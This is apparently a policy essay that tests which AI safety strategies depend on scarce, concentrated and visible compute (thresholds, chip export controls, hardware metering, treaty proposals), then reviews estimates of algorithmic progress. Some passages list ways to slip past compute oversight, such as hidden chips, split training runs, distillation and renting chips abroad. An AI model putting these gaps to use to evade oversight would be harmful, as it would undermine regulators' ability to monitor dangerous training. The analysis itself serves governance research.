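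Their example from business is the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to produce gas from the Troll field off Norway. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. European countries had an informal agreement to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union, and Shell's planners saw that a political thaw could end this agreement and bring in cheap Soviet gas. Their signposts included the rise of particular reformers, among them Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier.

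The story comes from a book by the scenario planner Peter Schwartz, and a single success is weak evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can prove it in the short term, and they propose the modest test of whether planners find it useful.

### Working through the gas-import plan

A company planning a gas import terminal in 2003 obviously depended on American gas staying too scarce to undercut imports. It also depended on exporters sending their cargoes to the United States rather than to Europe or Japan. The industry's history showed that the first assumption was vulnerable, because cheaper domestic gas had already closed most of the earlier terminals.

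Signposts for the first assumption could have come from records that anyone could consult.

| Signpost | When it would have appeared | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shale wells produce at least twice as much as vertical ones | July 2003 | only five wells |
| Many other companies apply to drill horizontal wells | end of 2003 (25 companies, more than 100 wells) | a permit may not lead to a well |
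| Shale's share of American gas doubles | by 2005 (from 1.6% to 4.1%) | still a small share |
| EIA sharply cuts its forecast of LNG imports | by December 2008 | too late to help |

These signposts benefit from hindsight. EIA expected much of the growth in unconventional gas to come from the Rocky Mountains, so a careful planner in 2003 might have watched wells there instead of in Texas. National gas output would have been a safer signpost because it covers every technique, but it did not start growing faster than forecast until the late 2000s. The specific signposts gave earlier warning, but only to someone who was watching the right technique.

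Shaping would have achieved little, since a terminal company could not stop other firms from drilling. Hedging could have helped more, but the company had to put its hedges in place before construction began. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to postpone a hedge only if a signpost will give them enough time to carry it out, or if they can do so quickly after the assumption has failed. Terminal builders could not count on either, because drillers could respond to high prices much faster than anyone could build or redesign a terminal.

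One hedge was to sell the capacity in advance. Cheniere did this with half of Sabine Pass and could have waited to build until it had sold the rest, though that would have moved the loss to its customers without removing it. Another was to hold only land options and permits until the signposts became clearer, which is roughly what most of the other developers did. A third was to choose a site with room for export equipment. Few people would have proposed that in 2003, when large-scale exports of American gas were hardly thinkable, but a planner who had imagined a gas surplus might have.

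### Assumptions nobody lists

The method helps only with assumptions that someone has listed. Dewar and colleagues concede that planners can't know when they have found them all, though they expect the list to improve each time an organisation repeats the exercise. They recommend asking outsiders what might change, because answering requires no knowledge of the organisation. In the Army's exercise, planners asked experts to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep and to choose ten yes-or-no questions that would reveal what the Army's job had become. All sixteen participants were based at RAND.

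Planners can also list an assumption and later drop it. If the list is too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest dropping the assumptions that carry the least risk, defined roughly as importance multiplied by the probability of failure. They are reluctant to do this early, because planners would once have been tempted to drop the possibility that the military threat in Europe might vanish. Assumptions that a quiet advance could break are especially likely to be dropped, since planners who give a technique little weight will also assign a low probability to the failure it could cause.

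## Which AI safety strategies depend on scarce compute?

RAND's planners start by listing the assumptions a plan depends on. Strategies that use compute to make AI safer depend on up to three: that powerful AI needs a lot of compute, that only a few actors will control that compute, and that outsiders can see and count it. A technical advance could make one of these assumptions false while the others remain true.

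### Why policymakers chose compute

According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms, the other two inputs to AI, because governments can detect, withhold and count it.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article, adds that developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, so a rule can apply before the model exists. A high enough threshold spares universities and small firms, which can't afford training runs that large. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

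AI chips also need special memory, which is in short supply (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that governments will find new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because new chips come from a handful of factories.

Outsiders can also count chips fairly well. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* uses satellite images and permits to estimate the compute of the largest sites, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. On 6 November 2026 it lowered its estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia by 9%, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100 equivalents (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*, 2026). That correction is small, but the estimate may still be off by more than 9%.

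### Thresholds in law

A training compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The count includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them.

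In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a stricter state bill, SB 1047, in 2024 but signed a narrower law the next year. That law, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers above the threshold with revenue of more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

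An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the European threshold in 12 days and the Californian one in about four months. Real training runs take longer because chips run below their top speed.

Compute thresholds depend on the assumption that dangerous models need more compute than the threshold and harmless ones mostly need less. But as developers use more compute, more ordinary models cross a fixed threshold, and as algorithms improve, a model below it can be dangerous. The Commission can change the European threshold, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so the European rule depends less on its threshold than the American ones do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold only to select models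 for closer inspection.

A second assumption is that developers report their compute honestly. Ansari found that neither the European Union nor the United States had an independent way to check the figures. A company could also split a run between providers or use distillation (training a small model on the output of a large one).

Legal thresholds, however, don't depend on compute staying concentrated. If 500 companies could afford 10^25 FLOP, the law would still apply to all of them, but regulators would have more work.

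### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The rules have changed often, as the table shows. Its sources are ABC News, *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sellers need a licence to export advanced AI chips to China |
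| January 2025 | A new rule adds quotas for many other countries and controls on exporting trained models |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the January rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to judge applications for H200-class chips case by case, having previously presumed refusal |
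| November 2026 | Sellers need a licence to supply data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are |

The H200 is a faster version of the H100. The January 2026 change by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licences, covers only chips on general sale in the United States (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists further conditions, including proof of sufficient American supply, testing by an American third party, and checks on customers.

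Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Since November 2023 they had needed a licence to receive advanced chips at their own sites abroad, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). The November 2026 rule extends this requirement to data centres that other companies own. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions. The government also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but made exceptions for American companies there.

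Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to begin hearings in Congress, Nvidia announced that cloud companies using its chips would have to verify their customers' identity and location (ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

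The controls have four critical assumptions:

1. AI that threatens American security needs large numbers of advanced chips.
2. China cannot make enough comparable chips itself.
3. Officials can tell where chips go after a sale, including through other countries.
4. Chinese companies cannot get the same compute by renting it abroad or by linking many weaker chips.

Ansari points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to check the third and fourth. The November 2026 rule addresses chip rental but does little about clusters of weaker chips, which were also a problem for the old supercomputer limits.

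Gupta and Reddie reject the first assumption for many military uses. They report that Ukraine's forces run small models, with millions of parameters, on Nvidia processors about 14 times less powerful than an H200. Another group used images of American and allied destroyers to build a dataset for training software to find the ships' radar and missile parts. Keeping large chips scarce would not stop uses like these. But this is an objection to using the controls against every kind of weapon, and it has little bearing on the most capable general models, which are the main focus of the other compute strategies.

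Gupta and Reddie also say the limits changed often because no one had defined the harm they were meant to prevent, so officials could treat them as bargaining chips in trade and industrial policy. The American supercomputer limits changed with the market for a similar reason.

### Monitoring built into chips

Export controls restrict who can buy a chip but not what the owner does with it. Several researchers want to build monitoring into the hardware. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least developed.

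Cloud companies' billing records and a site's electricity consumption are already useful for detecting AI training. Software that analyzes such signals has identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But no one in those tests was trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested how far the accuracy would fall if someone were.

Metering on the chip would be harder to fool. Ansari compares three designs:

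- One scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100.
- Another, called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), encloses the AI chip with a second processor in a tamper-proof case. The second processor checks all instructions and data going in and out.
- The cheapest adapts the performance counters that H100s already have. Engineers built those counters for finding faults, and an owner could reach them through the chip's own software.

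Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such metering, and another four years to install it widely enough. If they started now, most AI chips would carry meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes what rival countries would need before they trusted each other's chips. Inspectors from each side would watch the factories, and an international body would register factories, data centres and older chips without meters. Testers would take apart a random sample of finished chips. Testing one chip in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 fakes, since 1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63.

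Metering would still work if chips became plentiful, as long as almost all new ones had meters. But it needs manufacturing to stay concentrated, because inspectors can't watch hundreds of factories. It also depends on unmetered chips being too few or too weak to matter. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt the graphics chips in home computers and accept that some people will get small amounts of unregistered compute. That is reasonable only while nobody can train a dangerous model on those chips.

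### A ban on large training runs

The strictest proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Governments would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored data centres and track all new chips.

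The two limits work together. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could not quickly match a banned run. But if better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model with a tenth of that compute, the same cluster would need about ten weeks.

The agreement therefore also restricts research. Barnett, who works at MIRI and bases his analysis on this proposal, says the restrictions target work that raises general AI capabilities or improves distributed training, which spreads one training run over many separate clusters. Governments could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. Few people can advance the field, so it would be hard to recruit them unnoticed for a secret programme. Barnett concedes that this would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

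The agreement targets training because a finished model is much harder to control. Barnett says training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no government could convince another that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett says the limits work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and any model trained below the limit is harmless. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and new methods that need much less compute. Other items, such as chips spreading to countries that refuse inspection, would undermine the assumptions that compute stays concentrated and visible.

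### Plan A and Plan A*

MIRI's researchers want to stop AI progress. Others accept that it will continue but want to slow it, and in 2026 they disagreed about whether to restrict software or hardware.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but does not predict it. Its members put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

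Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the plan would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing chips, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of chips. Companies would keep training models in those centres, below a capability limit that the two governments would raise together.

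Under Plan A, most of the gains would come from building more compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's figures that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Software progress would nearly stop from about 2030. Companies could still study new algorithms, but they would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use.

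Plan A therefore needs hidden compute to be scarce, not compute overall. If a government hid 1.5% of the world's chips in 2030 and added none, the hidden share would fall to about 0.015% by 2033 as the legal stock grew. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. The plan also assumes that nobody will be able to train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the deal would become impossible to verify once someone could, and gives this as one reason to finish within a few decades.

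Forethought, a research group that mostly sympathises with the plan, worries that a collapse of the deal could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. A collapse in 2033 would therefore bring an explosion 25 times faster than one in 2030, and a collapse in 2040 would bring one about 600 times faster. Whoever broke the deal could also start using all the banned algorithms at once.

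Plan A relies on each side being able to threaten the other's data centres. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres too. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong post, replies that speed may matter less than how much people know by then about making AI safe, and that the delay would give them time to learn more.

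Plan A*, proposed in the online discussion after Plan A's release, would keep much of the agreement but heavily restrict the supply of compute and let algorithmic research continue. Its proposer thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself in many circumstances.

That estimate also assumes that researchers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms. Scarce chips would slow software progress if it depends mainly on large experiments, but if it depends mostly on ideas and small tests, it would continue at nearly full speed and gradually make the scarce chips sufficient. Hidden chips would also matter more under Plan A*. A government that hid 1.5% of the world's chips would keep roughly that share, because the legal stock would hardly grow.

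However, Plan A* would leave much less compute for a race if the agreement failed. Forethought leans towards a similar approach, which would ban new data centres and chip factories at first and raise capability slowly through software. Governments that started this way could add hardware later, but few would destroy data centres they had already built. Forethought acknowledges that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that very large models may be easier to supervise than small ones built with opaque new methods.

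### Proposals before the US Congress

The American proposals closest to becoming law depend much less on compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

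These duties apply to companies and their models, and a regulator could enforce them even if chips were cheap, as long as it knew who the leading developers were. But the waiting period may depend indirectly on scarce chips. An American developer can wait 90 days without losing its lead only if its foreign rivals are more than 90 days behind, and chip controls may be part of the reason they are behind.

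Congress had three main proposals in early December 2026, none of them yet law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The power to block a model depends on evidence that it is dangerous, which doesn't require compute to be scarce. But any such law has to define which models it covers, and if it uses a FLOP count, it makes the same critical assumption as the European threshold, though only for deciding whom to evaluate.

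### Strategies that do not need scarcity

Gupta and Reddie would replace compute limits with a definition of AI weaponisation based on intent, demonstrated capability and effects. Regulators would measure capability with regularly updated tests, so the definition would cover a small model that could design a dangerous virus but exclude a huge harmless one. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, by agreement with their developers. Barnett notes that governments relying on legal liability, or on companies reporting the results of their own safety checks, have less need to monitor training runs. He considers these approaches suitable only for governments that will accept much less certainty about safety.

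None of these strategies would fail if compute became cheap, but regulators can test only the models they know about, and courts award damages only after harm has occurred and only to people who can identify who caused it.

The table sorts each strategy's critical assumptions into the three kinds.

| Strategy | Powerful AI needs much compute | Compute stays in few hands | Outsiders can see and count compute |
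|---|---|---|---|
| Legal thresholds in Europe and US states | yes, except where regulators can designate smaller models | no | partly, since developers report their own figures |
| US chip export controls | yes | yes, with the United States and its allies controlling supply | yes, including after sale |
| Monitoring built into chips | yes, for exempt and older chips to be harmless | yes, in manufacturing | yes, with the meters doing the counting |
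| MIRI's ban on large training runs | yes | yes | yes |
| Plan A | yes, for secret projects | yes in manufacturing, though total compute grows | yes, for about 98.5% of chips |
| Plan A* | yes, for research as well as training | yes | yes |
| Amodei's proposals | not directly, but a lead over foreign rivals may need it | no | helpful for finding undeclared training |
| Bills before Congress | only if a FLOP count defines which models they cover | no | helpful for finding undeclared training |
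| Capability tests and effects-based rules | no | no | no |
| Liability and safety reporting | no | no | no |

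## How fast is the compute needed for a given AI capability falling?

Most of the strategies in the previous section assume that powerful AI needs a lot of compute. The compute needed for a given capability is falling, but estimates of how fast range from a factor of about 1.6 a year to a factor of 60 a year. Researchers have measured different things, and the rate for a leading company may differ from the rate for someone with a few dozen chips.

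### A curve that shifts left

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, each set of methods gives a rising curve, because more compute produces a more capable model. Better methods shift the curve to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. Algorithmic progress is the size of that shift. Most researchers count gains from better training data as algorithmic progress, and Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this makes the name misleading.

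Some estimates give a halving time and others a yearly factor. If the compute needed halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. A halving time of 8 months means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, and a tenfold fall each year means it halves about every 3.6 months.

Policy papers usually say the compute needed falls about threefold a year, a figure from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho. Ho's team examined how well hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given quality of prediction had halved every 8 months, falling by a factor of about 22,000 in total. The estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, and not the post-training that turns it into a useful assistant.

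In a 2026 article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho gives this estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Ho also writes that the study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

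### Newer estimates

The evaluation group METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of software task, timed by how long people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but developers were also using more compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same methods. Ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

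At that rate, doubling the horizon every seven months through compute alone would have required increasing compute nearly 14-fold each year. Developers increased training compute about fourfold a year, so better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues did the calculation more carefully and estimated a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Their estimate includes some of the gains from post-training.

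Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to solve a different problem. Models soon get nearly every question right on a typical benchmark, so no single test covers many years. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

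C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. When b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Across three families of Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

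The answer depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability rises with compute. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The Llama 2 models have a k of 0.20, which implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 4 a year. The Llama 3.1 models have a k of 0.12, which implies a factor of about 20. Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50.

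Aaron Scher used a more direct method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The estimated yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The median was 16-fold and the weighted mean, using weights that Scher chose, was about 60-fold. The median is the safer figure because a single outlier has little effect on it. Scher guessed that the reduction over the following year would be 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

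Outliers are a serious problem for this method. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extending that monthly rate over a year would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million. More likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Halving time |
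|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | length of software tasks, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | combined benchmark scores | 6 | 4.6 months |
| MIRI, median | cheapest model to match an old score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | the same | 60 | 2 months |

*Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others at MIT, found that the price of running a model of given benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After restricting the comparison to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it put algorithmic progress at about a factor of 3 a year. This is similar to Ho's figure, but Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it concerns the cost of running a model, whereas Ho's concerns the cost of training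 one.

After weighing most of these results, Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The published estimates are not fully independent, because Ho led two of the studies in the table and several use Epoch AI's data on training compute.

### Leading and catching up

MIRI's estimate is high partly because it measures how quickly anyone can match an old score, while the 2025 benchmark study mostly tracked the best models of each period. Matching an old score is easier than setting a new record because a follower knows that the result is possible and can often use the leader's model to reach it.

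One way to reach a given capability with less compute is distillation, in which a new model learns from the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute. This apparent 33-fold gain excludes the compute used to train the original.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. Including them changed the rate from 6 times a year to about 5, so distillation does not obviously explain the gap between their result and Scher's. But companies seldom say how they made a model, so some of the models in the main estimate may also be distilled.

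Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. A commenter objected that distillation should produce a single gain, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this steady improvement is enough. If a company distils a better large model into a smaller one, the smaller model can match last year's large model, so the cost of reaching a given score keeps falling.

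Distillation cannot produce a model much better than the best existing teacher. Followers can therefore progress at Scher's rate only if someone else has already trained a stronger model and given them access to it, for example by releasing its weights. A rule that stopped the strongest training runs would slow followers too, but only after they had learned what they could from existing models.

Other features of recent models also raise the catch-up rate. Developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks. Many are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so some of their capability comes from compute that users pay for when they run the model.

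### Gains that grow with scale

Ho was suspicious of the high estimates. Nearly six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so if efficiency improved 10 times a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. The two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested one explanation by training small language models with and without several well-known improvements. The largest improvement was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM around 2017. At about 10^15 FLOP, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to perform equally well. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test raised the total to about 76 times, compared with 22,000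 times in Ho's 2024 study.

The transformer's lead grew with compute. For both designs, the prediction error above an unavoidable minimum follows the formula

error = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, which makes it about 2.4 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments it was 7.9 at about 10^15 FLOP and 29 at about 3 × 10^16.

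Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360 times. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 comes from a change in how developers divided compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from. Until 2022, many put most of any extra compute into bigger models, when they should have increased both equally. This mistake reduced efficiency slightly in small training runs and much more in large ones. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the gain. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6.

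If this is right, much of the progress that Ho's 2024 study measured came not from steady invention but from developers using more compute, which made a couple of old inventions more valuable. The measured rate then depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a method that activates only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

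### What small developers gained

According to Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms gave a developer who stayed at 10^16 FLOP only about a 20-fold gain in a decade. Hardware improved about 32-fold over a similar period.

Several other results at small scale point to a rate well below 3 times a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with each year's public methods and public training data from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, rather than the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give. Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to show many of the gains, and that careful data filtering may matter less in large models, which can learn from a lot of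 mediocre text.

As a practical check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent public project called nanochat. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 times a year.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches a similar rate from an earlier version of Gundlach's figures. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, versus about every 7 months for developers who kept increasing their compute. Most of the gain at fixed compute came from the one-time switch to transformers.

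However, "small" in these experiments means very little compute. One H100 chip running at full speed performs 10^19 FLOP in less than three hours. The 16-chip cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored could reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about nine days, and at that scale Gundlach's extrapolation gives the full gain of 3,360. So hobbyists may have gained little from past inventions, but a government or company with a modest hidden cluster can use nearly all of them.

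A cluster of fixed size might benefit less from future inventions if they need more compute than it has. Forethought argues on these grounds that a firm limit on the size of training runs would work better than a threefold yearly fall in required compute suggests. Increasing compute while holding algorithms fixed would work worse, because larger experiments make it easier to notice new methods that depend on scale.

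### Doubts about the explanation

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might have done better at larger sizes, since few people have studied how to scale them up.

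The list of inventions is also short. It ends in 2023 and leaves out most methods used in the latest open models. A commenter on Byrnes's article listed more than a dozen omitted methods used in DeepSeek and Kimi models, including a training procedure called Muon that may double efficiency by itself. Gundlach replied that these were outside the period the study was meant to explain.

Some of the missing methods may also depend on scale. Forethought cites studies that estimate a gain of 7 to 20 times from mixture of experts in larger training runs, compared with the factor of 2 that Gundlach used. It also thinks reinforcement learning, which trains reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, probably works poorly below a certain size, but says nobody has measured this properly.

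Ho accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. In the year before Ho's article, models improved a great deal although training compute grew little. Better data is a more natural explanation than scale, but nobody knows how much of the gain from better data depends on scale.

### Inventing with little compute

Plan A*, which would limit chips and leave research free, slows algorithmic progress only if inventors need a lot of compute.

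*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without a full training run. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 at full speed could repeat them in about 11 hours.

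Limiting each research team to the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied, and so would limiting each team to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. Barnett works at MIRI, and the result supports MIRI's case for restricting research as well as chips, but the method is open enough for others to check.

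Barnett acknowledges that the count is incomplete. Published papers describe the experiments that worked and seldom the failures that came before them. Testing whether an idea works in a large model often takes far more compute than inventing it, and other teams may do that testing later. The list also excludes post-training and the leading companies' secret methods. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would learn to use it more carefully and would look for methods suited to small machines, an effect known as induced innovation.

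Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP per innovation has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a strict compute limit would then block more of them.

Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, assume in their main model that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of compute eventually halves algorithmic progress. They made this assumption partly because it simplifies the mathematics. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

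Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that combining improvements that work at any scale reduced the compute small models needed by a factor of up to 3.5, while several methods designed for large models made small ones worse. They argue that hardware limits would slow the largest advances but could not stop progress.

A researcher with few chips can probably still have good ideas but will find it harder to tell which ones matter. The transformer doesn't fully support either side of the debate over whether research progress depends on large amounts of compute. Its inventors needed little compute to show that it worked, but most of its value appeared only when others used far more.

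### Diminishing returns

Small developers might catch up even without better access to inventions, because each increase in compute helps less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a standard formula for the prediction error of a well-trained language model:

error = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

Increasing compute from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP reduces the error by 0.26. Increasing it from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP reduces the error by only 0.06, although it takes 10,000 times as much extra compute.

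One analysis compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending grows by a factor of about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8. The leader's advantage in prediction error grows for a little over three years, then shrinks, even though its advantage in compute keeps growing.

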